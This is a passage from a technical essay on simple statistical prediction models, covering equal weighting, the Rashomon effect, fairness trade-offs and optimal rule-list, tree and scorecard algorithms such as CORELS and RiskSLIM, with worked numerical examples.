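Here v is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average, and α = Mr / (1 + (M − 1)r), which approaches 1 as the predictors become more numerous or more correlated. In the admissions example, v² is 0.387 and α is 0.5625, which gives a squared correlation of 0.855, or a correlation of 0.92 as before. With 20 predictors that correlate 0.2 on average, fairly uneven weights (v² of 0.5) still give a squared correlation of 0.92.

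Rozeboom concluded that a second digit in a weight is usually wasted effort. This supports using scorecards with small whole-number weights, such as the parole card, as long as the rounding doesn't eliminate predictors, as it did in Ustun and Rudin's telemarketing trial.

### What small samples do to fitted weights

The best weights discussed so far are the true ones, which nobody knows. An analyst has to estimate them from past cases, and in a small sample the estimates can be far off. With 25 students, a predictor whose true correlation with the outcome is 0.2 will show a negative correlation about one time in six. Wainer adds that a few outliers can also distort fitted weights. Equal weights avoid both problems because they aren't estimated from the sample.

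In 1975 Michael Browne derived an approximation for how well fitted weights do on new cases. Shieh (2009), in *Exact Analysis of Squared Cross-Validity Coefficient in Predictive Regression Models*, reproduces it. If N is the number of past cases and ρ the correlation that perfect weights would reach, then

squared correlation on new cases ≈ ((N − M − 3)ρ⁴ + ρ²) / ((N − 2M − 2)ρ² + M)

For the admissions example, ρ² is 0.197 and ρ⁴ is 0.0389. With 50 past students, the numerator is 44 × 0.0389 + 0.197 = 1.91 and the denominator is 42 × 0.197 + 3 = 11.3. Their ratio is 0.169, and its square root is 0.411.

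| Weights | Correlation with ratings of new students |
|---|---|
| Fitted on 25 students | 0.384 |
| Fitted on 50 students | 0.411 |
| Equal | 0.411 |
| Fitted on 500 students | 0.441 |
| Best possible | 0.444 |

The fitted weights match equal weights at about 49 students, or 16 per predictor. Dawes, drawing on other researchers' simulations, advises that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per predictor to beat equal weights.

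Browne's approximation slightly overstates how well fitted weights predict in small samples with few predictors. Shieh compared it with exact values for normally distributed data. With 50 cases, five predictors and a ρ² of 0.2, the approximation gives a squared correlation of 0.149, while the exact value is 0.145. The true break-even point in the admissions example is therefore probably a few students higher than the approximation implies, but still within Dawes's range.

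A simulation by Drasgow, Dorans and Tucker, in *Estimators of the Squared Cross-Validity Coefficient*, illustrates how much accuracy fitting can lose with more predictors. They drew 100 samples in each of 48 set-ups and measured how well the fitted weights predicted in the whole population. In one set-up, perfect weights on 12 predictors would have explained 45 per cent of the variation. Weights fitted on 60 cases explained about 35 per cent on average, and weights fitted on 30 cases about 25 per cent. An estimate of the fitted weights' performance in the population, based on Browne's formula, was almost exactly right on average across the set-ups.

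The studies in Dawes's table mostly follow the same pattern. The psychiatric study had 861 patients and 11 predictors, about 78 patients per predictor, and fitted weights clearly beat equal ones on held-out cases. The studies of Illinois students' grades had 90 students and 10 predictors, nine students per predictor, and equal weights did slightly better. The fitted weights reached 0.69 on the students used to fit them but only 0.57 on held-out students.

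The Oregon ratings fit this pattern less well. Dawes fitted the weights on half of the 111 students, about 18 per predictor, so fitted and equal weights should have predicted about equally well. Instead, the correlation was 0.48 for equal weights and 0.38 for fitted ones. But a correlation measured on about 55 students is uncertain by about 0.2 either way, so much of that gap may be luck.

The break-even point also depends on how much the predictors differ in their correlation with the ratings. If all three admissions measures correlated 0.3 with the ratings, no amount of data could produce better weights than equal ones. If they correlated 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, predictions using weights fitted on 25 students would correlate about 0.45 with the ratings, compared with 0.365 for equal weights.

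Einhorn and Hogarth would give up equal weights once a large sample shows that the true weights differ. Wainer disagrees, arguing that even perfect weights improve predictions very little. In the admissions example, fitting the weights to the records of 500 past students raises the correlation by 0.03. A university with those records and a computer has little reason not to use the fitted weights, but a small clinic without such records loses only a little accuracy by using equal ones.

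Equal weights can also be used when there are no outcomes to fit to. Dawes gives the example of a department that wants to predict how fulfilled its students will be in their careers, which nobody could measure for at least 20 years. The department can still add up test scores, grades and letters, though without outcomes it can't check how accurate the sum is.

### When equal weights fail

The first condition is that the analyst knows whether each predictor rises or falls with the outcome. In the admissions example, scoring the letters backwards, so that a glowing letter lowers the total, reduces the correlation from 0.411 to 0.323. Reversing the test scores instead reduces it to 0.065, which is almost useless. Wainer therefore advises leaving out any predictor whose direction is in doubt.

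Sometimes a predictor's direction is obvious. Dawes and a colleague predicted marital happiness by subtracting how often couples argued from how often they had sex. Only two of 30 happily married couples argued more often than they had sex, while all 12 unhappy couples did. In other cases the analyst has to use the data to choose the direction, which makes equal weights somewhat more vulnerable to chance patterns in the sample. Wainer suggests computing fitted weights first to see which predictors to drop or reverse. Burgess also used the records to set the direction of each of his parole headings, but with 1,000 men per institution he was unlikely to get many of the important ones wrong.

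Adding weak predictors can make a model less accurate, even when their weights have the right sign. In the version of the admissions example with correlations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the test score alone would correlate 0.5 with the ratings. Adding grades and letters at the same weight as the test score lowers the correlation to 0.365.

Having more predictors doesn't always help. Rozeboom warns that equal weights can do badly when predictors fall into clusters. Suppose there are ten measures of ability, which all matter equally, and ten measures of sociability, which don't matter at all. The two groups are unrelated, but the measures within each group are equally closely related to each other. The sum of all 20 then correlates only 0.71 with the sum of the ten ability measures, and doubling the size of both groups would not change this.

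#### Effects that reverse

Another condition is that each predictor's effect keeps the same direction, whatever its own level and the values of the other predictors. Dawes calls such relationships "conditionally monotone". Body temperature doesn't meet this condition because very low and very high readings are both dangerous. If a hospital has equal numbers of patients at 35, 37 and 39 degrees and only the middle group is safe, temperature has no correlation with danger. Recoding temperature as distance from 37 degrees solves the problem, but someone has to recognize that it needs recoding.

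Recoding a single predictor doesn't help when the outcome depends only on how two predictors combine. Imagine 400 patients, half with a bacterial infection and half with a viral one. In each half, 100 get an antibiotic and 100 an antiviral, and patients recover only if the drug matches the infection.

| | Antibiotic | Antiviral |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterial infection | 100 of 100 recover | 0 of 100 recover |
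| Viral infection | 0 of 100 recover | 100 of 100 recover |

Half the patients recover in every row and every column, so neither infection type nor treatment correlates with recovery. A weighted sum of the two ranks patients no better than chance (an AUC of 0.5), whatever its weights. With a cut-off, it can classify at most 300 of the 400 patients correctly, for example by predicting recovery only for bacterial infections treated with the antibiotic. The sum fails because it adds the two facts together, and a short rule list, which is also a simple model, would classify every patient correctly.

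Interactions between features do little harm to the predictions of a simple weighted sum, as long as each feature always pushes the outcome in the same direction. In the ellipse experiment that Dawes reports, the researchers calculated each ellipse's value as ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are its size, eccentricity and greyness. Every term is a product, so the effect of each feature depends on the other two. An equally weighted sum of the three features still correlated 0.97 with the true values.

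#### Predictors that pull against each other

Equal weights also fail when predictors have a strong negative correlation. Suppose a commuter scores three ways of getting to work from 0 to 10 on speed and on cheapness. The car gets 10 and 0, the bus 5 and 6, and walking 0 and 10. With equal weights, the totals are 10, 11 and 10, which barely separate the options. If the commuter cares three times as much about speed, the totals are 30, 21 and 10, and the car is clearly best. McClelland calculates that with a correlation of −0.93 and true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights explain only about 12 per cent of the variation in what the person wants.

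McClelland argues that such conflicts are normal when someone has to choose the best option, because people easily reject an option that is worse on every count. An admissions committee has no trouble choosing between an applicant with high test scores and high grades and one with neither. The hard cases are applicants with only one of these, and among them the two measures correlate negatively even if they correlate positively among all applicants. The objection is weaker when a formula has to score everyone who comes before a parole board or a lender, not just the close contenders.

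Dawes and McClelland draw different lessons from a 1974 dispute in Denver, where the police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets and civil liberties groups objected. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and had ballistics experts rate the candidates. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each aim should count, so the researchers weighted the aims equally. They found a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker than the standard one and less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council accepted it.

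Dawes counts this as a success for simple addition. But McClelland points out that only three of the 80 bullets could come out best under any weighting of stopping power against injury, and which of the three did so depended on the weights. If stopping power deserved a weight of 0.7, the bullet chosen by equal weights would provide only 65 per cent of the value of the best one. No recorded outcome could show which weights were right. Equal weighting was a reasonable political compromise, but the flat maximum doesn't justify it.

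### Same predictors, different models

All these results compare sets of weights on the same predictors, so they don't imply that a short formula will match a model that uses more information. Suppose the university adds a work sample that correlates 0.3 with later ratings and is unrelated to the other three measures. The equally weighted sum's correlation with those ratings then rises from 0.411 to 0.498, above the 0.444 that perfect weights could achieve with the original three.

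The algebra also doesn't cover models that can fit other shapes. Boosted trees could learn from past cases that both low and high temperatures are dangerous, or that a drug has to match an infection, without anyone specifying these patterns in advance. Only a test on parole or credit records can show whether they contain strong patterns of this kind.

An equally weighted total also isn't a probability. An analyst needs past outcomes to turn totals into calibrated risks, even if choosing the weights required none.

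Two formulas with similar accuracy can treat individuals differently. In the admissions example, the equal weights and the best weights produce totals that correlate at 0.92. If the totals follow a normal distribution and the university admits the top fifth, roughly one in five of the applicants admitted under one formula would be rejected under the other. Statisticians call a collection of models with nearly the same accuracy a Rashomon set, and the university's choice among them can decide whether an applicant near the cut-off is admitted.

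## Whether an accurate simple model must exist

The statistician Leo Breiman observed in 2001 that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the effect undermines Breiman's own belief that accurate models usually have to be complicated, because if a data set has a huge number of good models, some of them are likely to be simple.

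The question matters because finding the best scorecard or small tree can take a computer impractically long, and a failed search doesn't show that no accurate simple model exists. A mathematical argument could at least indicate whether the search is worth starting.

### Counting the good models

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, start from a class of models F, for instance all decision trees up to seven questions deep. L(f) is the average loss of a model f on past cases, such as its share of wrong predictions, and f* is the model in the class with the lowest loss. For a chosen margin θ, the Rashomon set is

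R(F, θ) = {all f in F with L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ}

and the Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of F. If the best tree misclassifies 300 of 1,000 parole files and θ is 0.01, every tree with at most 310 mistakes belongs to the set. If 2,000 out of 100,000 trees qualify, the ratio is 2 per cent.

The models in an infinite class can't be counted, so the analyst has to decide how much weight to give each part of the class. Coupkova and Boutin (2024), in *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets*, point out that this choice is largely arbitrary. For example, if the good cut-offs on a risk scale lie between 40 and 44, the Rashomon ratio is 4 per cent when the analyst considers cut-offs from 0 to 100, but 0.4 per cent when the analyst considers cut-offs from 0 to 1,000, even though the data are the same.

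### The packing argument

Semenova and colleagues need a measure of the distance between two models, such as the average difference between their predictions, to infer from the existence of many good models that a simple one exists. They also assume that models a distance δ apart differ in loss by at most Kδ, for some fixed number K, and that every good complex model has a simple model within δ of it.

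The ball around a complex model contains every model within δ of it, including at least one simple model. If several such balls fit inside the Rashomon set without overlapping, their simple models are all different, and they are all nearly optimal because the balls lie inside the set. The number of accurate simple models is therefore at least the maximum number of balls that fit, so if 40 fit, there are at least 40 accurate simple models.

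Smoothness limits how much the loss can rise when the analyst switches to a nearby model. If K is 0.4 and the simple model closest to the best complex one is 0.02 away, switching adds at most 0.008 to the loss, which is within the margin of 0.01.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that there is always a simple model close to an accurate complex one. Semenova and colleagues support this assumption with results from approximation theory, including one for models that divide people into N cells on a fixed grid and give everyone in a cell the same score. The upper bound on the error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where d is the number of predictors. Halving that bound takes twice as many cells with one predictor, but 1,024 times as many with ten. Models that closely approximate complex ones can therefore still be far too large for anyone to read.

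A large Rashomon set helps most when simple models are spread thinly across the complex class. In one example, the complex class has 100,000 models, and 1 per cent of them are nearly optimal. If the simple class were 526 models picked at random from the complex class, the chance that none would be in the Rashomon set would be about 0.5 per cent. But real scorecards aren't a random sample of complex models, as Semenova and colleagues accept, and the real share of nearly optimal models can be minute. Coupkova and Boutin note that the larger ratios in the earlier experiments were around 10^−39, so random picking would essentially never have found a nearly optimal model.

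An analyst can check few of these conditions before finding a simple model. The analyst chooses the loss function, so its smoothness is easy to verify. Mathematicians have also worked out how closely some model classes approximate others. But nobody can compute the Rashomon set for future cases, which is the set that matters for new decisions.

When several standard methods do about equally well on a dataset, that is a good reason to look for an accurate simple model, though it doesn't prove that one exists. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, ran seven methods on data from the credit-scoring company FICO, using 23 facts about borrowers' credit history. Six of the seven, including boosted trees and a neural network, had test AUCs between 0.789 and 0.806. A decision tree with only seven leaves got about 72 per cent of cases right, the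 same as the boosted trees and the neural network.

### From noise to simplicity

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tries to explain why there are so often many good models for data about people. Noise here means randomness in the outcome. For example, whether a released prisoner commits another crime may depend on whether he finds a job next spring, which no file can record in advance.

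1. Noise makes a model's measured error more variable. For a model that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the variance of the loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If chance flips 20 per cent of the outcomes, the model is wrong 26 per cent of the time and the variance rises to 0.19.
2. With more variance, performance on past cases becomes a worse guide to performance on new ones.
3. The analyst notices this in cross-validation and switches to a simpler class of models, for instance shallower trees.
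4. A larger share of the simpler class is nearly optimal, so by the packing argument an even simpler model may do just as well.

For the second step they prove a ceiling on how far a good model's error on new cases can exceed its error on past ones:

gap ≤ 2A/(3n) + √(2σ²A/n)

Here n is the number of past cases, σ² is the largest variance among the good models, and A is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the number of good models to the accepted chance that the ceiling fails. With 1,000 cases, 10,000 good models and a 5 per cent chance of failure, A is 12.2, and the rise in variance from 0.09 to 0.19 lifts the ceiling from 5.5 to 7.7 percentage points. A higher ceiling doesn't prove that the gap grows, but when Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real data sets, the gap did grow and the best tree depth fell.

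They prove the fourth step for decision trees that are fully grown to a fixed depth. The proof's conditions include that every ending of every good tree gets clearly more past cases right than wrong (at least ten more, with 1,000 cases and a margin of 0.01), and that some predictors are too poor to produce a good tree on their own. For ridge regression, which fits a linear formula while penalising large weights, they prove directly that adding random noise to the predictors raises the Rashomon ratio. They also computed the ratio for 19 data sets, and it fell as trees got deeper or linear formulas got longer. They acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments like these.

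The argument shows that noise favours simpler models, but these may still be too complex to read. In the same experiments, noise reduced the best number of trees in a boosted model, but a model with 50 trees instead of 500 is still opaque. More data can also offset the noise. With 4,000 cases instead of 1,000, the ceiling for the noisier outcomes drops to 3.6 points, lower than it was before the noise was added, so the analyst can use a more complicated model again.

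Rudin uses this reasoning to separate noisy problems from nearly certain ones. In a noisy problem, such as predicting rearrest or loan default, two people with identical records can have different outcomes. In a nearly certain problem, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph, the input determines the answer. Very large neural networks now dominate image recognition, but Rudin argues that they can't bring similar gains on noisy problems, where many models, including simple ones, already perform about as well as possible.

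The distinction is a useful guide but has exceptions in both directions. In the earlier example of matching drugs to infections, the outcomes were completely certain, and a short rule list predicted all of them. Rudin and colleagues mention MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, on which almost every method does well because the digits are easy to tell apart. Noise also depends on what the file contains. A stroke that looks random given age and blood pressure may look much less random once a brain scan is added.

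### What a coarse rule throws away

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, ask what happens when a rule lumps together people with different records and gives them all the average score. They assume that people's prospects depend only on their full record, not on which of two social groups they belong to, and that the better the record, the more common it is in the advantaged group relative to the disadvantaged one.

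One of their examples is a college that stops reading admissions essays. Suppose it has 200 applicants, half of them disadvantaged.

| Grades | Essay | Chance of doing well | Advantaged | Disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | 90% | 48 | 12 |
| High | Weak | 50% | 24 | 16 |
| Low | Strong | 40% | 16 | 24 |
| Low | Weak | 10% | 12 | 48 |

If the college looks only at grades, it estimates that each of the 100 applicants with high grades has a 74 per cent chance of doing well. It has 50 places, so it draws lots among them. The next table compares this rule with three others.

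| Rule for 50 places | Expected to do well | Disadvantaged students admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Grades only | 37.0 | 14 |
| Grades only, but disadvantaged applicants with high grades and strong essays go first | 38.1 | 19 |
| Grades and group | 38.3 | 0 |
| Grades and essays | 45.0 | 10 |

The second rule beats the grades-only rule on both counts. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every simple rule, some more complicated rule is at least as good on both counts for any number of places, and strictly better on both for some number.

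They also prove that ignoring information gives the college a reason to discriminate. Among applicants with high grades, 77 per cent of the advantaged and 67 per cent of the disadvantaged would do well. The rates differ because fewer of the disadvantaged have strong essays. A college that cares only about results and hasn't read the essays therefore gains by marking disadvantaged applicants down. If it reads them, group membership no longer helps it predict who will do well. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in a field experiment by Agan and Starr, who found that racial gaps in employer callbacks widened after local laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records.

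However, using all the information doesn't necessarily help the disadvantaged group. Reading every essay gives the college its best results, but the number of disadvantaged students falls from 14 to 10. The rule that improves both measures puts disadvantaged applicants ahead of advantaged ones with identical records, which may be illegal for some groups. The proof also doesn't show how large the improvement is. In its general form, it applies to any rule that ignores group membership and gives people with different prospects the same average score, so an opaque model that does this is open to the same criticism.

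Rudin and colleagues reply that Kleinberg and Mullainathan simplify a function that is already fixed, which usually reduces accuracy, whereas an analyst normally fits a model to noisy outcomes. This is only a partial answer, because the essays still matter at the college even though its outcomes are noisy too. Even applicants with high grades and strong essays fail one time in ten. If the college had records of only 20 past students, it might not be able to tell how much the essays matter, and leaving them out could be sensible. With 20,000 records it could tell, so noise would no longer justify leaving them out.

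### When a regulator should allow a complex model

In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) also account for the interests of whoever builds the model. A lender wants the most accurate credit score, while a regulator also cares about gaps between ethnic groups or losses in a recession. The regulator can require a short linear formula and control all of it, or allow a complex model and control only a simple summary of it, such as the weights in the five-variable formula that best approximates its scores.

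If she controls only the summary, the lender follows her wishes on everything the summary captures and its own wishes on the rest. She then loses whatever part of their disagreement the summary misses. If she insists on a short formula, no disagreement remains, but she loses the part of her own ideal model that a short formula can't reproduce. She should therefore allow the complex model when

unexplained part of the disagreement < unexplained part of her ideal model

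with both parts measured as average squared errors. If they are 0.002 and 0.009, she should allow it. If a short formula came within 0.001 of her ideal, she should insist on the formula. The result assumes that she knows how the data are distributed and that she and the lender care about the same applicants.

A hospital that buys a screening model may have a different mix of patients from the one the vendor used. Suppose patients with high blood pressure have a 40 per cent risk of some disease if they also have a heart condition, and a 10 per cent risk if they don't. Among patients with high blood pressure, 20 per cent of the vendor's and 60 per cent of the hospital's have the heart condition. With enough data, a model that uses both facts gives the right risk for every patient, so the vendor and the hospital can agree on it. A model that uses only blood pressure gives all these patients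 a risk of 16 per cent, which is the correct average for the vendor's patients, but the average for the hospital's is 28 per cent.

Blattner and colleagues tested the lending case on about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model was a set of boosted trees with 518 variables. Each lender approved anyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85 per cent. The approval gap is the majority's approval rate minus the minority's.

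| Model | Approval gap, percentage points | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, unrestricted | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Five-variable formula, lender's choice | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Five-variable formula, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, with a summary built on predictors of repayment | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, with a summary built on predictors of minority status | 0.0 | 0.1031 |

The complex models with a controlled summary had smaller gaps and smaller errors than either short formula. Loan default is a noisy outcome, so this result shows that noise alone doesn't guarantee that a very short formula will do as well as a complex model when there are hundreds of variables and more than 200,000 training cases. But five-variable linear formulas are a weak test of simple models. Rudin counts additive models and carefully optimised trees as simple, and considers plain linear formulas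 too crude for many problems because they can't, for example, let risk fall with age and then level off.

The regulator's summary also protects only against the problem she designed it to address. A rejected applicant still couldn't recompute the score or find a mistake in it, and the comparison doesn't account for the value of being able to do so.

### Why both sides can be right

Whether a model belongs to the Rashomon set depends only on its average loss. With 1,000 applicants and a margin of one percentage point, a simple model can make ten more mistakes than the best one and still belong. If all ten extra mistakes fall on a group of 50 people, that group's error rate rises by 20 points. So a simple model can be nearly optimal on average and still discard information that matters a great deal to some of the people it scores, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan warn.

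Blattner and colleagues' condition is also compatible with the Rashomon argument. When a short formula comes very close to the regulator's ideal model, she should normally insist on the formula, because the right-hand side of the inequality is nearly zero. The packing argument gives reasons to expect such a formula for some data sets, but she has to search to find out whether one exists for hers.

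### Choosing among equally accurate models

If there are many good models, the choice between them affects individuals. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) compared linear formulas for predicting rearrest, using data on people scored by COMPAS. Another formula within one percentage point of the most accurate one reversed its prediction for 17 per cent of people. For 44 per cent, at least one formula within that margin disagreed with the most accurate one.

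Disagreement among good models can also affect some groups more than others. In a related data set on violent crime, good models disagreed about 72.9 per cent of African-Americans and 37.2 per cent of white people. All of these models were weighted sums, so using formulas that people can read doesn't eliminate the disagreement.

The noise that makes simple models competitive also raises the limit on how much models in the Rashomon set can disagree. Semenova and colleagues prove that two different sets of predictions from the Rashomon set disagree, on average, on at most a share 2e(1 − e) + 2θ of cases, where θ is the set's margin and e is the best model's error rate plus θ. With a margin of 0.01, this limit is 13 per cent when the best model is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and 45 per cent when it is wrong 30 per cent of the time.

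For risk estimates, analysts also have to decide how big a difference counts as a conflict. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) notes that the right threshold may differ between medicine and criminal justice. It also describes the option of withholding predictions for people on whom good models conflict. On the rearrest data, that would leave 44 per cent of cases for a person to decide.

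Rudin and colleagues see the abundance of good models as an opportunity, because a court could pick the one that treats groups most equally or best fits what experts know. A lender could just as easily pick the one that suits its business. The rejected models are nearly as accurate, so accuracy can't justify either choice, and whoever chooses has to give the people affected some other reason.

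## How accurate simple models are fitted

Even if an accurate scorecard or small tree exists, an analyst has to find it. The usual shortcuts are to fit an ordinary model and simplify it afterwards, or to build a simple one a step at a time. Both are fast but can miss a much better model of the same size.

### Rounding and greedy growth

Suppose a logistic regression gives three conditions weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, and the analyst rounds them to whole points. The points become 0, 0 and 1, so the first two conditions no longer count toward the score, although meeting both multiplies a person's odds of the outcome by 2.2. Rounding each weight separately also leaves the other weights unadjusted, even though changing one alters the best values for the others.

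In 2016, Sharad Goel and colleagues used rounding to make a search rule for the New York police. They cut a regression from 7,705 variables to 98, kept the three with the largest weights and rounded those weights. An officer would add 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for a suspicious bulge and 1 for sights or sounds of criminal activity, and search anyone whose total reached a threshold. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) tested this rule on the same stops. With a threshold of 1, officers would search more than 30 per cent of the people they stopped. With a threshold of 2 or more, they would find less than 25 per cent of the weapons. Because the weights are whole numbers, there is no useful threshold between 1 and 2. Angelino and colleagues also fitted rule lists of similar length directly. These found at least 40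 per cent of the weapons with well under 25 per cent of people searched, though some also used the location of the stop.

The standard way to grow a decision tree is greedy. The program picks the single question that best separates the outcomes, divides the cases by their answers, and repeats this in each branch without reconsidering earlier questions. In the earlier example, 400 patients recover only if their drug matches their infection. If 55 per cent of the younger patients and 45 per cent of the older ones recover, and age is unrelated to infection or drug, a greedy program splits the patients by age first, because neither infection nor drug predicts recovery alone. If it can make only one more split in each branch, it classifies 220 of the 400 patients correctly. A tree that splits by infection and then by drug classifies all 400 correctly.

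Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, prove that a greedily grown tree can do little better than guessing on data where another tree of the same depth is almost perfect. Gaps this large are rare in real data. The comparisons they cite found that greedy trees were on average one to two percentage points less accurate than optimal ones, and up to ten points less accurate on some data sets.

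Greedy trees can also be needlessly large. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* warns that a greedy method might use 200 conditions when five would be just as accurate.

### Rule lists with a proof

CORELS, the program that Angelino and colleagues built, looks for the rule list with the lowest cost, where

cost = share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

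The analyst chooses the penalty λ. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by more than one percentage point. The program starts with an empty list, which gives everyone the same prediction, and adds rules built from a set of candidate conditions such as "aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences".

CORELS can prove that a rule list is the best without examining all the others. The first rules in a list determine the predictions for every file they apply to, so later rules can't correct their mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 files and a list's score is its error rate plus a penalty, λ, of 0.01 per rule, where lower is better. The best list so far has three rules and 330 errors, so it scores 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. If a pair of opening rules has already misclassified 335 files, any longer list that starts with this pair will score at least 0.335 + 0.03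 = 0.365, so CORELS can discard them all. With 122 candidate conditions, that eliminates about 1.7 million lists of up to five rules in one step.

Several other bounds narrow the search further:

- In the best list, every rule must decide at least a share λ of the cases, here ten people, because a rule that decides fewer can't prevent enough errors to justify its penalty.
- If two lists open with the same conditions in a different order, the program needs to extend only the more accurate one.
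- If 12 people have identical records and five of them were arrested, every possible list misclassifies at least five of them, so the program can count those errors in advance.

On Florida arrest records with 122 candidate conditions, CORELS examined 28 million rule-list openings in 36 seconds. Checking every list of up to five rules would have taken nine hours, and checking every list of up to ten would have taken 21 million years. When Angelino and colleagues switched off the bound for identical records, the search slowed at least 180-fold and ran out of memory before finishing.

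Results on another set of New York police stops, with 46 candidate conditions, show that the penalty has a large effect on how much computation the search takes.

| Penalty per rule | Rules in the best list | Time to find it | Time to prove it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.002 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 0.0025 | 6 to 10 | 56 seconds | 27 minutes |

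The program spends most of its time on the proof. An analyst who stops it early will often have the best list already, but won't know it. The proof covers only past cases, the chosen penalty and the candidate conditions that the analyst supplied. It can't show that the list will predict well next year, or rule out a better way of dividing ages.

### Sparse trees

GOSDT, a related program, applies the same idea to trees, with a penalty for each ending instead of each rule. Once a question has divided the cases into two groups, the best way to continue in one group doesn't depend on the other, so the program solves each group separately. It stores the answer and reuses it whenever a different sequence of questions leads to the same group. It stops splitting a group when the penalty for another ending would cancel any possible reduction in errors. With 1,000 files and a penalty of 0.01, each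 extra ending counts as much as ten errors, so the program doesn't split a group if a single prediction for the whole group makes ten errors or fewer.

Depth is the main obstacle to fitting a tree. With 100 yes-or-no predictors, each level offers up to 200 combinations of question and answer, which allows up to 8 million possible sequences at depth three and 320 billion at depth five. Most of these tree-fitting programs need yes-or-no predictors, so age has to be converted into many of them ("under 25?", "under 26?" and so on).

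Babbar and colleagues found that greedy choices do the most harm near the top of a tree and little near the bottom. To reduce the work, their program, SPLIT, tries every combination of questions only for the first levels, assuming that greedy choices will follow. It then replaces the greedy lower parts with optimal ones. On bicycle rental data, SPLIT took about ten seconds and GOSDT about 1,000, with similar results. A faster version of SPLIT took about one second.

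Merging identical records also speeds up fitting. If a tree may use only ten yes-or-no predictors to predict a yes-or-no outcome, there are at most 2,048 different records, however many people the data cover. Tu and Fan (2026) use this in *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* to speed up an exact search by as much as 121 times. The resulting tree is provably the best for those ten predictors. But when their program also picks the predictors, it does so by trial and improvement, so the tree is not proven to be the best for the full set of predictors.

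Zou, Mao and colleagues (2026) report in *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* that most exact methods still struggle beyond depth five on large data sets. Their approximate method grows trees of depth eight on up to 60 million rows, and on their eight larger data sets it was on average 3.7 percentage points more accurate than greedy trees. It guarantees the best tree only at depth two. A tree of depth eight can have 256 leaves, too many for anyone to read as a whole.

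*Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) notes that many exact search programs, if stopped early, return an unfinished or lopsided tree that can be worse than a greedy one. Billa and colleagues found in their benchmark that methods that optimise for small size take much longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". An extra hour of computing is trivial for a parole rule that a state will use for years, but it matters more to an analyst who needs to refit hundreds of models.

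### Scorecards

RiskSLIM, the software behind Ustun and Rudin's parole card, chooses whole-number points directly instead of rounding them afterwards. It minimises

average logistic loss + λ × number of items on the card

The logistic loss for one person is −ln(p), where p is the probability the card gave to the actual outcome. If the card gives a man a 73 per cent chance of arrest, the loss is 0.31 if the police arrest him and 1.31 if they don't. Because the loss is larger when a wrong prediction is more confident, minimising it favours cards that give calibrated risks as well as a good ranking.

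If each item can have from −10 to 10 points, 20 possible items allow about 3 × 10²⁶ cards. RiskSLIM can search them because the logistic loss is shaped like a bowl, so a flat plane that touches it at one point lies below it everywhere else. Each such plane gives a lower limit on the loss for every card the program hasn't tried.

For example, suppose a scorecard has one item and no constant, and the police arrest 70 per cent of the people who meet the item's condition. The program first tries 0 points. The tangent to the loss curve at 0 slopes downwards, so the program next tries the highest allowed value, 10, and draws a second tangent there. It then tries the whole number at which the higher of the two lines is lowest, which is 1.

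| Points tried | Loss | Line below the loss, for b points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 − 0.2b |
| 10 | 3.000 | 0.3b |
| 1 | 0.613 | 0.582 + 0.031b |

According to the three lines, 2 points would give a loss of at least 0.644, and every other untried value would give a larger one. So 1 point is the best choice, and the program has proved this by trying three of the 21 values. With more items, RiskSLIM alternates between adding planes and dividing the remaining cards into smaller groups. Rudin reports that it can solve problems with any number of cases and a moderate number of variables within a few minutes. Doctors often attempt the same task by hand, and one of her collaborators had spent months adding, removing and rounding variables before using RiskSLIM.

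FasterRisk, which Jiachang Liu and colleagues published in 2022, omits the proof to run faster. It first finds several good sets of unrounded weights for a few items, then looks for a multiplier that makes each set easy to round. Multiplying the earlier weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8 by 2.5 gives 1, 1 and 2 with no rounding error, so all three conditions stay on the card. The card then divides the total by 2.5 before converting it into a risk.

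Ustun and Rudin also used RiskSLIM to build a card that predicts seizures in hospital patients from recordings of their brain activity.

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |
| Any pattern repeating more than twice a second | 1 |
| Epileptiform discharges (sharp spikes typical of epilepsy) | 1 |
| Any of three named abnormal patterns | 1 |
| Fast or sharp activity on top of a pattern | 1 |
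| An earlier seizure | 1 |

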